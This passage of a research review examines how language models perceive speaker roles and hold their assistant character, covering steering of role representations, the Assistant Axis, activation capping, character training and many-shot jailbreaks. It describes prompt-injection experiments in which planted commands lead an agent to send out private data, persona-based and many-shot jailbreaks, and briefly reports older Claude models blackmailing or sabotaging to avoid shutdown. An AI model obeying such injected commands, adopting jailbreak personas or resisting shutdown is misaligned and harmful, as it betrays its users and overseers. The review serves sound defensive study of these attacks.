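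This argument doesn't account for the possibility that the framing affects Userness and compliance separately. Suppose the library assistant finds a note on a web page attributing the command below it to the reader. The assistant could represent the command as tool output throughout, but obey it because it believes the note and assumes the reader agreed. The same note might also raise the command's Userness. Userness and compliance would then rise together without a single hidden factor of the kind Ye describes.

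A regression in the appendix to Ye and colleagues' paper is consistent with such a route. At the same level of Userness, the odds of success were about 2.3 times as high for framings that declared a user as for framings that declared the assistant, and about half as high for framings that declared a tool (coefficients 0.84 and −0.64, standard errors 0.37 and 0.32). If declarations worked only through Userness as the probe measures it, these ratios should be close to 1. But the probe is an imperfect measure, so the declaration coefficients could include part of the effect of true role perception. The regression cannot separate the two explanations.

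A factor could also satisfy all of Ye's conditions without representing who is speaking. User tags mark text as something to act on, and tool tags mark it as something to consult. So a representation of "this is an instruction to carry out" would vary with genuine tags, respond to false declarations and lead to compliance. It is reasonable to count this as part of role when studying prompt injection, but Account A is about the source of a text, not its authority.

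### Steering Userness directly

In July 2026, a team at CAMBRIA, a programme hosted by the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative, carried out the intervention that Ye's argument had tried to do without. They asked gpt-oss-20b to summarize a web page containing a planted command to send out private data. The text before the command declared that it came from a user in one version and from a tool in the other. The team averaged the activations of the command's tokens in each version and subtracted the tool average from the user average. Because the tokens were identical, the resulting vector captured only the declaration's effect.

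They added multiples of this vector at a middle layer and measured the effect with a role probe three layers later. Adding a vector less than half as long as the activation brought Userness close to 100%, and steering in the opposite direction did the same for Toolness. They then let the agent continue its task, with 50 runs at each steering strength. Steering the tool-declared command towards "user" raised attack success steadily from near 0 to nearly 80%. Steering the user-declared command towards "tool" lowered it to near 0. For comparison, they ran 20 trials at each strength with a random vector.

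The rise is the more informative half of the result because damage to the activations, which can easily stop an agent from completing an upload, will rarely make it complete one it would otherwise have ignored. Chance is also an implausible explanation, since the margin of error for 50 runs at 80% is about 11 percentage points.

The task may matter more than the method in explaining why this steering worked when Mogford's did not. A model trained to deliberate about harmful questions has many chances to reconsider, whereas an agent that mistakes a command for the user's may simply carry it out. Five people had emailed the original team to say that steering did not work, and all of them had tried it only on forged reasoning. The method could also have contributed, since the CAMBRIA team used a difference between averages, which Sadeghi and Becker's results would favour over a probe's weights.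 But Mogford's compliance direction was also built from a difference between groups, and it failed.

The experiment covers one model and one task, and steering does not always have the same effect in other contexts. *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026) reports that the same intervention pushed a model's answers one way in an empty prompt and the opposite way in a long conversation.

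The vector may also encode more than role. The user-declared command usually succeeded and the tool-declared one usually failed, so the difference between them could include anything that leads the model to comply with that particular command. Random vectors do not rule this out, because they encode neither role nor compliance. A stricter test would derive the vector from neutral passages inside genuine user and tool tags, as in the probes' training data, and then apply it to a planted command. If attack success still rose, the wording of the declaration and the content of the command could not be the cause. One could also add the vector to harmful requests that a user makes openly. Those requests are already user text, so more compliance would suggest that the vector makes the model more obedient in general.

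### Later experiments on other models

No later study has repeated the CAMBRIA experiment on another model. Yu and colleagues ran the closest test, though they use "role" to mean whether a command is an instruction to carry out or data to process. They gave Qwen-2.5-7B one prompt that called for a weather tool and another that called for a calculator, then swapped only the coordinate along their role direction between the two. At later layers, this changed the model's choice of tool in 82–98% of cases, while swapping everything else changed it in 4–7%.

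A single coordinate can therefore matter more than all the others combined, which further weakens Mogford's 95% clue. But both prompts were instructions, so the exchange cannot have worked by turning data into an instruction. The "role" direction evidently also carries information about which tool to use, and the CAMBRIA vector could similarly mix role with other information.

The direction also transferred poorly to more realistic attacks. In simulated Slack conversations, steering against it left attack success near the starting rate of 34.6%. A direction derived from successful and failed attacks in the same setting lowered the rate to 21.2%. Yu and colleagues found the same contrast in Llama-3.1-8B.

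Wen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do LLMs Decide to Break the Rules?*, give a reason for caution about Mogford's finding that role changes did no better than random ones. They replaced the activations of complying runs with the average from runs that had resisted. In a pilot with 44 commands hidden in retrieved text, an average from similar attacks reversed compliance in only 7–16% of cases, while an average from direct attacks, where the contrast between complying and resisting was cleaner, reversed it in 95.5%. Mogford's contrast between styled and reworded passages may also have been too noisy. The effect was also weaker in reasoning models and in mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their parameters for each token), and gpt-oss-20b is both.

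There is good evidence that Userness has a causal effect on compliance in one model, because raising it without changing the text makes the model obey a planted command. It is not yet clear whether the perceived source or the perceived authority causes this effect. For CoTness, the evidence shows that reasoning style affects compliance and that CoTness predicts compliance, but no one has yet changed CoTness on its own and shown that compliance follows. A vector derived from styled and reworded passages would also capture every other difference between them, and one derived from tags may miss what style contributes.

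### Character was not measured

None of these experiments measured the assistant's character. Wen and colleagues came closest. They had their models play a customer service agent and counted an attack as successful when the model broke character. But in practice they scored whether the model followed the injected command, which it could do in the same courteous voice as before.

The CAMBRIA method could nevertheless supply the missing test of account A. Researchers could steer a harmless passage of tool output towards "user", ask the model about something unrelated, and measure the reply's tone and position along the Assistant Axis. Only account A predicts a change in character, because the passage would register as the user's words rather than the assistant's. Mogford's experience suggests two controls. Steering equally hard in a random direction would show whether any large disturbance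 alters the tone, and steering in a direction already known to change the persona would show whether the measurements can detect a change.

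## The Assistant Axis: how the assistant character is represented and how it slips

To find out whether a misread role changes a model's character, researchers need a way to read character from the activations. One common tool is the persona vector, a direction that corresponds to a single trait such as sycophancy or malice. Chen and colleagues introduced the method in *Persona Vectors* (2025), and Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining*, describe it step by step. To build a vector for malice, they instruct a model to be malicious in one set of prompts and harmless in another, and collect its answers. A second model scores each answer for the trait and for coherence, and they keep only the answers that do well enough on both. They then average the activations over the tokens of the remaining answers and subtract one group's average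 from the other's:

*v = h̄₊ − h̄₋*,

where *h̄₊* is the average for the malicious answers and *h̄₋* the average for the harmless ones. The vector gives a reading of the trait in new activations and can also steer the model. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026) applies the same formula to 53 traits.

Researchers can take this reading from the prompt, before the model has written anything. In *Neural Transparency* (2025), readings rose roughly in a straight line as researchers requested more of a trait in the system prompt, on a five-step scale. The reading reflects what the prompt calls for, and the reply may fall short of it. In *Diagnosing and Repairing Persona Collapse in LLM Advice*, Kumar, Vold and colleagues (2026) found that probes reading only the prompt identified whether a situation called for comfort, challenge or practical help more accurately than the model's replies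 reflected it.

### Mapping 275 characters

The assistant has many traits at once, so a vector for one trait cannot locate it. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) therefore mapped 275 whole characters, ranging from consultants and tutors to ghosts and hives, in three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. (They call the characters "roles", which is not the sense of "role" in "role tag".) They wrote five system prompts for each character and asked the same 240 questions under each prompt, which gave 1,200 answers per character.

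A judge model separated the answers in which the model fully became the character from those in which it still called itself an AI. Lu and colleagues averaged the activations within each group to get a vector for the character. They collected another 1,200 answers from the model as itself, some with no system prompt and some with a prompt to respond normally, and used them to get a vector for the default assistant.

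They then applied principal component analysis to the character vectors. This method finds the direction along which the vectors vary most, then the direction perpendicular to it along which they vary most, and so on. Depending on the model, 4 to 19 directions accounted for 70% of the variation among characters.

The first direction was nearly the same in all three models. The characters' positions along it correlated at more than 0.92 for every pair of models. Bards, ghosts and leviathans were at one end, and evaluators, reviewers and consultants were at the other. Later directions matched less well. The second ran from collective beings such as swarms to individuals such as teenagers in Qwen and Llama, but from informal to systematic characters in Gemma.

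The default assistant was almost at one end of the first direction. On a scale where the two most extreme characters on each direction are at 0 and 1, it was 0.03 from the nearer end of the first direction and between 0.27 and 0.50 from the nearer end of each of the next nine. Inside these models, characters apparently differ mainly in how much they resemble the assistant.

Lu and colleagues define the Assistant Axis directly, without using the principal components:

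*a = μ − (1/n) Σ r_i*,

where *μ* is the average activation of the default assistant and the *r_i* are the vectors of the *n* fully played characters. At the middle layer of each model, the cosine similarity between this axis and the first component was above 0.71 (a value of 1 would mean the same direction). They recommend the subtraction for other models, where the first component might turn out to capture something else.

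The axis mixes identity with manner of speaking because of how it is defined. The role-play side of the subtraction contains only answers in which the model did not mention being an AI, and many of its characters speak in a heightened style. A reply can therefore move along the axis through a change in either identity or style. Persona space as a whole also accounts for only 19–34% of the variation in activations across ordinary chat replies. Most of the rest probably reflects the replies' topics and sentence structure.

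A single number may also fail to distinguish between different ways of resembling the assistant. In Gemma-3-4B, Danilov and colleagues found that the English teacher persona was closest to the assistant in tone and subject matter, but the factory robot persona had the most strongly active features for the assistant's own traits and identity. For their experiments, they built a direction much like the Assistant Axis, but they used it only as a measuring scale and did not treat it as the only correct line between assistant and persona.

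### The axis before post-training

Post-training gives a chat model its assistant character, but the axis seems to exist already in the base model, the version before post-training. Lu and colleagues ran the post-trained Gemma's answers through its base model and repeated the analysis. The base model's three main directions had cosine similarities of 0.93, 0.87 and 0.83 with those of the post-trained model. Both versions processed the same text, which could explain some of the similarity.

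Steering provides better evidence. Lu and colleagues took the axis from post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and used it to steer the base models as they completed openings such as "My job is to". Steering harder towards the assistant end produced more completions about therapists and consultants and fewer about people with a religious or spiritual purpose. When the completion was a self-description, the speaker became friendlier and more helpful. The assistant therefore appears to draw on helpful human characters learned in pretraining, with associations such as being an AI added later.

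Vectors for single traits also appear early in pretraining. Moskvoretskii and colleagues examined 17 pretraining checkpoints of OLMo-3-7B and could extract working persona vectors after only 0.22% of pretraining. The traits developed at different rates, with the vector for evil reaching its full effect early and the one for humour still weak at the end. Vectors from early checkpoints could steer the finished chat model, even though the earliest had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the vectors for the same traits at the end of pretraining.

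This history matters for account A, which holds that one representation serves both role and character. Base models have no training in taking turns, so the axis cannot have begun as a representation of the assistant's turn. But the model might have reused a direction that already represented helpful professionals when it learned to recognize its own turn. The two representations would then overlap, even though the one for character came first.

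### Steering away from the assistant and back

Lu and colleagues tested whether the direction has a causal effect on the assistant character, because a direction that only correlates with the character couldn't be used to stabilize it. They chose 50 characters close to the assistant, such as a lawyer or a debugger. Unsteered models usually take on such a character while still identifying themselves as language models. The researchers told a model to play one of the characters, asked it questions such as "Who are you?", and steered it away from the assistant end of the axis.

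All three models became more likely to claim another identity. As an economist, Qwen claimed to have been born in São Paulo, and as a debugger it introduced itself as a man with more than ten years' experience. Gemma mostly adopted nonhuman identities, while Llama adopted human and nonhuman ones about equally often. Under stronger steering, the models often drifted into mystical, theatrical prose, whatever character they were assigned.

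Steering in the other direction made persona-based jailbreaks less effective. These attacks tell a model to play a character who would willingly answer a harmful request. Lu and colleagues used 1,100 combinations of persona and question from an existing collection covering 44 kinds of harm. The attacks produced harmful answers 65.3–88.5% of the time, depending on the model, compared with 0.5–4.5% for the same kind of question without the persona.

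Steering towards the assistant lowered the success rate significantly. Outright refusals increased only slightly, and only in some models; more often, the model answered harmlessly. For example, when Llama was told to play an extremist and asked how to disrupt polluting businesses, the unsteered model suggested vandalism and cyberattacks, while the steered model suggested boycotts and reports to regulators. Steering away from the assistant raised the success rate a little.

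The axis could still combine several traits that the model learned together in training, including a general tendency to avoid harm that is unrelated to identity. Pushing the model towards the assistant would then reduce harmful answers without making the persona any less convincing. The push also changes the identity the model claims, so the axis does affect persona, but persona may not account for the whole effect on harm.

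### Drift in ordinary conversations

Models also move away from the assistant end of the axis when no one is attacking them. Lu and colleagues had three other models (Kimi K2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5) play users in conversations of up to 15 turns. Some simulated users asked for help with code or writing, some worked through emotional troubles, and some wanted to discuss the nature of AI. The model under study had no system prompt.

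The model moved only slightly in the coding and writing conversations, staying within the assistant's usual range, but moved well towards the other end of the axis in the therapy-like and philosophical ones. This happened in all three models, whichever model played the user. The coding result may not extend to much longer work, because *ContextEcho* (2026) found substantial drift in some of 23 frontier models during long sessions as coding agents.

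Low positions on the axis tended to follow messages in which users disclosed something painful, pressed the model to reflect on its own processes, demanded to know what it experienced, or asked for writing in a distinctive voice. Requests for a checklist, a technical explanation or an edit kept the model near the assistant end.

To measure the influence of these messages, Lu and colleagues converted each one into a vector that summarizes its meaning and used the vector to predict where the model's next reply would fall on the axis. The vectors explained 53–77% of the variation in the reply's position (*R²* of 0.53–0.77), but only about 10% of the variation in how far the model had moved since its previous reply. The researchers conclude that the position depends mainly on the latest message and much less on where the model was before.

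The figures fit that conclusion without establishing it. Suppose that the position after message *m_t* is *f(m_t)* plus some noise *e_t*. The change since the previous reply is then

*f(m_t) − f(m_{t−1}) + e_t − e_{t−1}*.

Messages within a conversation tend to resemble one another, so the first two terms nearly cancel and the change is mostly noise, which would produce the pattern in the data. But a message is also evidence of what kind of conversation it belongs to. If a model drifted gradually during every conversation about grief, a message about grief would predict a low position on the axis even though the whole conversation caused the drift.

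One of their case studies gives more direct support. A user's opening message had Qwen play a broker of inside information, and Qwen's position on the axis dropped as it began to comply. Questions about the broker's background lowered the position further, while requests for practical explanations raised it. After enough explanations, Qwen was back in the assistant's range. It then refused the next harmful request in half of the reruns, although it had consistently answered the earlier ones. Giving explanations, which is familiar work for an assistant, had partly restored the assistant character even though the instruction that started the role-play hadn't changed.

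Models may also differ in how quickly they slip out of the assistant character. Danilov and colleagues identified a feature in Gemma-3-4B that is active when the model speaks from inside a character. The feature appeared in only 4.3% of the default assistant's replies overall, but in 23% of replies in one group where users expressed stress, the highest rate of any group, and in 16% in a group where they expressed anger. In such cases the assistant sometimes became theatrical or added stage directions, and suppressing the feature restored its usual manner. Over several turns of emotional conversation, Gemma switched into this mode at once, whereas Llama-3.1-8B drifted into it gradually.

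Distance from the assistant also makes harmful answers more likely. In another experiment, Lu and colleagues gave a model one of the 275 character prompts and a harmless question, measured the reply's position on the axis, and then asked one of 440 harmful questions. The position of the first reply correlated with the rate of harmful answers to the second question at 0.39–0.52, so it accounts for roughly 15–27% of the variation in that rate (the square of the correlation).

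How harmful the model's answers are also depends much on which character it has become. Angels and demons are about equally far from the assistant, but the demon gives more harmful answers. Replies near the assistant end of the axis almost never led to harm. A low position is therefore a warning that the model may have taken on a harmful character, but the character may equally be harmless.

### Activation capping

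Constant steering towards the assistant would alter every reply, including those that need no correction. Lu and colleagues instead intervene only when the activation falls too low along the axis. At each token, they replace the activation *h* with

*h − v · min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)*,

where *v* is the Assistant Axis, scaled here to length one, *⟨h, v⟩* is the dot product that gives the current position, and *τ* is the lowest position allowed. Although they call this activation capping, the formula sets a floor.

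As a two-dimensional example, let *v* = (0.6, 0.8) and *τ* = 1.4, and suppose a token's activation is *h* = (2, −1). Its position on the axis is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, which is 1.0 below the floor. The minimum in the formula is therefore −1, so the method adds *v* to *h* and produces (2.6, −0.2). The new position is 2.6 × 0.6 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 1.4, exactly at the floor. The part of *h* at right angles to the axis stays the same. If the original position had been 2.0, the minimum would have been 0 and the formula would have left *h* unchanged.

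Lu and colleagues had to cap 8 of 64 layers in Qwen and 16 of 80 in Llama to get a useful effect. The floor that worked best was close to the default assistant's average position, so the method must also nudge many ordinary replies that naturally fall below that average.

With the best settings, harmful responses to persona-based jailbreaks fell by nearly 60%. Performance did not fall on four benchmarks of instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and some settings raised a few scores slightly. Lu and colleagues chose these settings from many combinations of layers and floors by looking at the same kinds of scores, so the 60% figure may be somewhat optimistic. A 60% reduction in the jailbreak success rates of 65.3–88.5% would still leave rates of roughly 26–35%.

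The researchers also replayed conversations that had gone badly. In one, a user came to believe in a discovery about AI consciousness and mentioned that their family was worried. The original Qwen encouraged the belief, while the capped version hedged and pointed the user towards healthier behaviour. In another, a distressed user told Llama they wanted to leave the world behind. The original model endorsed this, while the capped version recognized serious distress and encouraged contact with other people. Because the replays kept the user's messages fixed, they do not show how a person would have responded to the capped model.

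As the broker of inside information, by contrast, Qwen stayed in character under capping but refused the harmful requests or suggested ethical alternatives. A model can evidently keep much of the assistant's conduct while playing someone else, which agrees with Danilov and colleagues' finding that role-play personas retain many of the assistant's features.

Keeping a model in its default character helps only as far as that character suits the situation. Kumar and colleagues compared human replies to 1,280 requests for advice on Reddit with replies from GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. The models took the same supportive, reassuring approach in 91.3–99.8% of cases, while people did so in 46.2%. Someone who is deceiving themselves may need to be challenged, and making such an assistant more stable would not make it more likely to challenge them. Kumar and colleagues also trained a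 model and steered it towards other approaches. This changed how often it used each approach but did not reliably improve its advice.

Capping also has practical limits. The operator must change the activations while the model runs, and Lu and colleagues tested capping only on open, non-reasoning models of moderate size. They leave open whether the same axis exists in frontier models, reasoning models and mixture-of-experts models.

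### Training a steadier character

Developers can also try to build the character into the model's weights through character training. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open version of this method in *Open Character Training*. They described each of 11 personas, including a sarcastic one, a loving one and a malicious one, in about ten first-person statements. A larger model played each persona, and they trained three small models, with 4 to 8 billion parameters, to favor the larger model's answers over their own. Each small model then generated reflections on its new character and conversations with itself, and they trained it on 12,000 of these transcripts.

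The first test of stability was an instruction to drop any role-play and answer as the model's true self. A classifier then measured whether the trained persona was still recognizable in the replies. Models given their persona by a system prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Steered personas persisted much better than prompted ones in Llama and Gemma, but poorly in Qwen. Character training had the best average result, and it produced more coherent replies than steering in 78–94% of comparisons.

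A second test is more relevant to roles. The model before character training wrote the first reply in its ordinary voice, and the trained model had to continue when the user asked to hear more. The classifier's F1 score, which is 1 when it identifies every persona correctly, was 0.86–0.95 for the fully trained models and 0.66–0.84 for models that had learned only from the larger model's answers.

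The first reply in this test was a prefill that gave evidence for a different character. Role tags would not have revealed the problem, since the prefill was correctly tagged as the assistant's text. Training made the model more likely to keep its own character despite this evidence. The training could therefore protect against some forged replies even if the model still treated them as its own.

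Maiya and colleagues gave the malicious persona the same training as the others, so this kind of stability is not evidence that the character is good. They also tested stability in short exchanges, not in the long emotional conversations where Lu and colleagues saw the most drift.

Anthropic has tested whether good character carries over to situations unlike those in training. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied fictional dilemmas in which older Claude models sometimes turned to blackmail or sabotage, for example to avoid being shut down. Training Claude Sonnet 4 on examples of an assistant behaving well in similar dilemmas lowered the rate of misconduct only from 22% to 15%. The rate fell to about 3% when the answers in the training examples also included ethical reasoning.

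Training on 3 million tokens in which a user faced the dilemma and the assistant gave advice had as much effect as training on 85 million tokens modelled on the test. The advice data also led to better results in a broader audit of the model's behaviour. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic sets for Claude, combined with stories about admirable AIs, reduced the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%. The gains from such documents lasted through further reinforcement learning.

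Kutasov and colleagues also found signs that the character was not fully attached to the model. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved considerably more often when the AI in the scenario was not named Claude. After training on the documents, models answered differently when asked what Claude believes and what "you" believe, and the difference persisted even in Claude Opus 4.5. In all these cases the model was writing in its own turn, but whether it used the character from training varied.

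OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* gives less reason for confidence. Researchers trained a model on documents about well-behaved or badly behaved AIs at a stage between pretraining and post-training. The documents about badly behaved AIs made the model behave worse in settings close to those in the documents, but the effect tended to disappear once the model learned to reason. On realistic tests of chat and agents, the two kinds of documents led to about the same results. One possible reason Anthropic's findings differ is that Kutasov and colleagues later used reinforcement learning aimed at harmlessness, which would tend to reinforce the character.

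Lindsey wrote for Anthropic's interpretability team in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training often generalizes poorly, and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This judgment rests on experience with current models rather than on one experiment, but it comes from the company that reported the gains in May. Character training can make a persona more robust, but nobody can yet count on it to hold in situations the developers did not foresee.

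### Correct tags and a changed character

In Lu and colleagues' main experiments, the character changed even though every tag was correct. The persona-based jailbreaks were system prompts in the system role, and users described their troubles in user turns. The role probes identified correctly tagged user text in all four models, and a distressed person's message does not obviously resemble tool output or a model's reasoning. The character could therefore drift without any mistake about who was speaking.

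Better role perception would do little to prevent such drift, and it might even help a jailbreak placed in the system prompt. Someone who controls the system prompt can assign a persona without forging a role, and a model that correctly identified the prompt's role would be more likely to adopt that persona. Role perception should help more when the persona comes from a web page or another source without the authority to assign one.

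These results favour accounts B and C over account A, but the test is incomplete because Lu and colleagues did not measure roles. Under account A, the character can drift in an emotional conversation only if the representation of role moves too. Role scores might well move, because more intimate or theatrical replies would sound less like typical assistant text, and their Assistantness could fall.

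The order of events would then matter. A fall in Assistantness would be a consequence of drift if it appeared only after the model had written several unusual replies, but it could be a cause if it appeared before the first one. Recording the role scores and the position on the axis at every turn would show which changed first, though only steering could show that one caused the other.

Role and character could also share features without sharing a whole representation, and style is the most plausible link. Ye and colleagues found that style moved text along the directions that encode role. Danilov and colleagues found that style also affects character. They identified 11 features across three layers of Gemma that make writing more vivid and literary. Suppressing any of them made the assistant reappear in role-play and stories, either as a commentator or in how the characters spoke. Amplifying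 them moved the model further towards its personas, along the scale that resembles the Assistant Axis, than amplifying randomly chosen features did.

A single feature for literary style might therefore make a passage sound less like assistant text and also move the model away from its assistant character. The same wording would then affect two separate judgments, which is the kind of common cause account B describes. This would support account A only if both judgments also used the same direction.

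The model also seems to encode character information where the software marks the role. Danilov and colleagues took many of their readings at the tokens between the user's message and the reply, including the tag that opens the model's turn. At the last of these tokens, the number of features that distinguished the assistant, the personas and the stories rose from 18 in an early layer to 90 in a late one. But one activation vector can hold many kinds of information in different directions, so character information at the tag doesn't show that the model represents character and role in the same way.

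Researchers could measure the overlap using the existing neutral passages from the role probes' training data. They could average the difference in activations between the copies in user tags and those in assistant tags, then compute the cosine similarity between this difference and the Assistant Axis at each layer. In a space of 5,000 dimensions, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity within about 0.03 of zero, so even a value of 0.2 would be far above chance. If the directions did overlap, capping activations along the Assistant Axis should also change the model's role scores in later layers by about the amount the overlap predicts. A much larger change would suggest that the model uses the axis to identify the speaker.

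## Many-shot attacks: how repeated examples change the character a model plays

The effect of a many-shot attack is easier to measure than that of a distressing conversation, because researchers can vary the number of examples of misbehaviour in the prompt and record how often the model then misbehaves. When a distressing conversation moves a model away from its assistant character, it is hard to tell how much any one message contributed.

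These attacks also involve both role and character. The examples are forged replies that a model could mistake for its own earlier words, and they portray an assistant quite unlike the one the model's developers trained.

### A power law in the number of examples

*Many-shot Jailbreaking* (Anil, Durmus and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that uses a single prompt. The prompt contains example exchanges in which an assistant answers a user's harmful questions, followed by the request the attacker wants answered. With up to four examples, Claude 2.0 gave harmful answers to about 0.4% of requests for help with deception. The rate was 5.9% with 16 examples, 36.7% with 64 and 72.7% with 205, and was still rising at the longest prompts. On a questionnaire about psychopathic traits, five models from four developers gave the psychopathic answer almost every time after about 128 examples.

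To describe the growth precisely, Anil and colleagues measured the probability *P* that a model gives to a harmful answer after *n* examples. On average,

*−log P = C n^(−α) + K*.

The left side shrinks as the harmful answer becomes more likely. *C* sets how unlikely the answer is at the start, *α* sets how fast examples change that, and *K* is a floor that the left side cannot fall below, however many examples are added. If *K* is zero, the relation is a straight line on logarithmic axes, where *C* sets the height and *α* sets the slope.

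Ordinary safety training raised the line without making it less steep, so an attacker needs a longer prompt but can still succeed. This held for supervised training and reinforcement learning, and also when Anil and colleagues trained models specifically to answer harmlessly after as many as ten bad examples. If *K* is zero and training doubles *C*, for example, the number of examples needed to reach the same *P* grows by a factor of 2^(1/*α*), which is 4 if *α* is 1/2 and 16 if *α* is 1/4. That can be enough protection for a model that accepts only short prompts, but context windows had grown from about 4,000 tokens to as many as 10 million in roughly a year.

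The curve is also difficult to flatten without side effects. Anil and colleagues found power laws of the same form when models learned harmless tasks from examples, such as answering trivia and commonsense questions. Larger models learned faster from examples, which made them more vulnerable to the attack. If the attack relies on a model's general ability to pick up patterns from context, suppressing that ability would also make the model less useful.

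The choice of examples mattered too. Examples only from the discrimination category did not make Claude 2.0 help with deception, whereas examples from every category *except* deception worked about as well as examples of deception. The persona account can explain this. A run of bigoted answers is good evidence for a bigoted assistant, who might still refuse to help with a fraud, while answers to every kind of harmful question suggest an assistant who refuses nothing.

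### How imitation labels come to resemble real ones

An attacker who cannot insert real role tags has to use substitutes. Anil and colleagues tried swapping the user and assistant labels, translating them into another language, and replacing them with "Question" and "Answer". On prompts meant to make the model insult its user, these changes changed the height of the line but left its slope about the same. If anything, unfamiliar labels made the attack more effective, possibly because safety training had not covered conversations in those formats.

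In an appendix to the paper, Anil and colleagues examined how a model processes unfamiliar speaker labels. They took 1,000 conversations between users and an assistant from a training dataset and averaged the activations at the user tags and the assistant tags separately. They subtracted the user average from the assistant average to get a user-to-assistant vector. In other conversations, they replaced the tags with unrelated words, either two fruits or two first names. They then measured the cosine similarity between the vector and the layer 27 activation (of 60 layers) at each occurrence of a replacement label, and averaged the results over 100 conversations.

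At first, the labels showed little of the difference seen between real tags. Over the first few exchanges, the assistant's label moved towards the assistant end of the vector and the user's label towards the user end. With real tags, the similarity barely changed during the conversation. Anil and colleagues also removed the opening user message so that the assistant spoke first, which the model would rarely have seen in training. The labels then started the wrong way round, but this reversed as the conversation went on.

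So a model can infer from context which label belongs to the assistant, and it represents that label somewhat like the real tag. This is the closest that research on many-shot attacks has come to demonstrating role confusion. It falls short because the replacement labels stood where the real tags had been, so no real tag contradicted them. In an attack inside a user message, the real tag marks everything as the user's, and the model would have to represent the forged replies as assistant text despite that tag.

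The vector's meaning is also uncertain because it comes from the tags' own tokens. At a tag, a model is predicting the text that follows, which is usually a question or request after a user tag and an answer after an assistant tag. The labels may have come to align because the model learned to predict answers after one of them. Ye and colleagues' role probes avoided this problem by leaving out the tags' tokens.

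The appendix also did not measure character. The conversations were ordinary, and the assistant presumably behaved as usual. But the labels aligned within a few exchanges, whereas the success rate for deception was 1.2% after 8 examples and 72.7% after 205. If labels align as quickly during an attack, the model has identified the "assistant" long before it starts to behave like the one in the examples. Most of the power-law growth must then come from something other than the labels.

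### Examples as evidence for a persona

One candidate is the gradual accumulation of evidence about character. Bigelow, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026), in *Belief Dynamics Reveal the Dual Nature of In-Context Learning and Activation Steering*, turned this idea into an equation and tested its predictions. They suppose that a model weighs a target persona *c* against everything else, *c′*. The updating rule is the same as in the persona selection model, but written in log odds:

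*log [p(c | x) / p(c′ | x)] = log [p(c) / p(c′)] + log [p(x | c) / p(x | c′)]*.

The first term on the right is the prior log odds, the model's leaning before it sees any examples. The second measures how much more likely the examples are under the persona than under the alternative.

If every example counted equally, the second term would grow in proportion to the number of examples, *N*. Earlier work, including the power law of Anil and colleagues, indicates that later examples add less. Bigelow and colleagues assume that the *n*th example contributes an amount proportional to *n*^(−*α*), and adding up *N* such contributions gives a total roughly proportional to *N*^(1−*α*). Steering the model along the persona's direction with strength *m* adds a constant amount, whatever the context contains. The result is

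*log odds = a m + b + γ N^(1−α)*,

where *b* is the prior log odds, *a* is the effect of a unit of steering, and *γ* is the weight of the examples. Because the terms add, steering can stand in for examples and examples for steering. Setting the log odds to zero gives the number of examples at which the persona becomes more likely than not:

*N\* = [−(a m + b) / γ]^(1/(1−α))*.

The tests used five personas. Three were based on the traits that psychologists call the dark triad (psychopathy, Machiavellianism and narcissism). The other two were a moral nihilist and someone who believes that life has no meaning. Each persona had a dataset of 1,000 questions about whether the model would say a given statement. The persona would answer "yes" to half of them and "no" to the rest, so a model cannot match it by always agreeing. Bigelow and colleagues gave Llama-3.1-8B up to 128 answered questions,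 steered it at various strengths, and recorded the probability of the persona's answer to a new question.

The researchers then fitted the equation with some steering strengths left out and used it to predict the model's behaviour at those strengths. Predicted and measured probabilities correlated at 0.98, averaged over the five personas. The predicted crossover points *N\** correlated with the observed ones at 0.97. The probability correlations were about as high in Qwen-2.5-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-70B. The 70B model needed only a few examples to begin matching a persona, in line with the earlier finding that larger models learn faster from context.

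Bigelow and colleagues fitted the equation to averages over many prompts rather than to individual conversations. It failed under very strong steering, which pushed answers towards chance, and in one small model, phi-4-mini, steering had no clear effect. The equation also predicted behaviour well (*r* = 0.96) on a task with no persona, where examples taught the model to swap the labels for positive, neutral and negative financial news. It therefore describes how examples and steering combine to establish a pattern, which need not be a character. A model that gives a psychopath's answers on a questionnaire might have adopted the persona more broadly, or it might have learned only how to fill in the questionnaire. Asking it for unrelated advice after the last example would help to distinguish the two.

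Other formulas also fit curves of this kind. Arora, Jurafsky and colleagues (2024), in *Bayesian scaling laws for in-context learning*, compared a Bayesian law with three alternatives on seven models of 1 to 405 billion parameters. They found little difference in accuracy, so they do not claim to have shown that language models reason in a Bayesian way. Anil and colleagues derived a power law from a toy model with no beliefs in it. In this model, a single attention head averages a vector over all the examples, and the rest of the network acts on the average. As the number of examples *n* grows, the average settles down and the gap between the expected success rate and its limit shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*.

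The Bayesian version is useful mainly because its terms can be interpreted, which helps explain why safety training only delayed the attack. Arora and colleagues fitted their law to Llama 3.1 8B before and after instruction tuning. Tuning made harmful behaviour less likely at the outset, but the model still learned it from examples. With enough examples, the probability of harmful behaviour rose to a plateau both before and after tuning. In the equation, tuning lowered *b* but barely changed *γ*. Arora and colleagues suggest that the amount of tuning may be too small compared with pretraining. In small models that they trained on artificial data, heavier fine-tuning began to weaken the models' knowledge of the disfavoured behaviour, though larger models needed more fine-tuning.

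### Changing the prior or the weight of each example

To illustrate how the two terms differ, suppose the log odds of a harmful persona are −6 + √*N* after *N* examples. The persona's probability is 0.25% with no examples and reaches 50% at *N* = 36. A developer could make the assistant character steadier by lowering the prior to −8, which moves the 50% point to *N* = 64. Or the developer could leave the prior alone and have the model give each example half as much weight, perhaps because it comes from the wrong source. The log odds are then −6 + ½√*N*, and the 50% point moves to *N* = 144.

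| Illustration | Probability at *N* = 36 | At *N* = 64 | At *N* = 144 | Crossover |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original: −6 + √*N* | 50% | 88% | 99.8% | 36 |
| Steadier character: −8 + √*N* | 12% | 50% | 98% | 64 |
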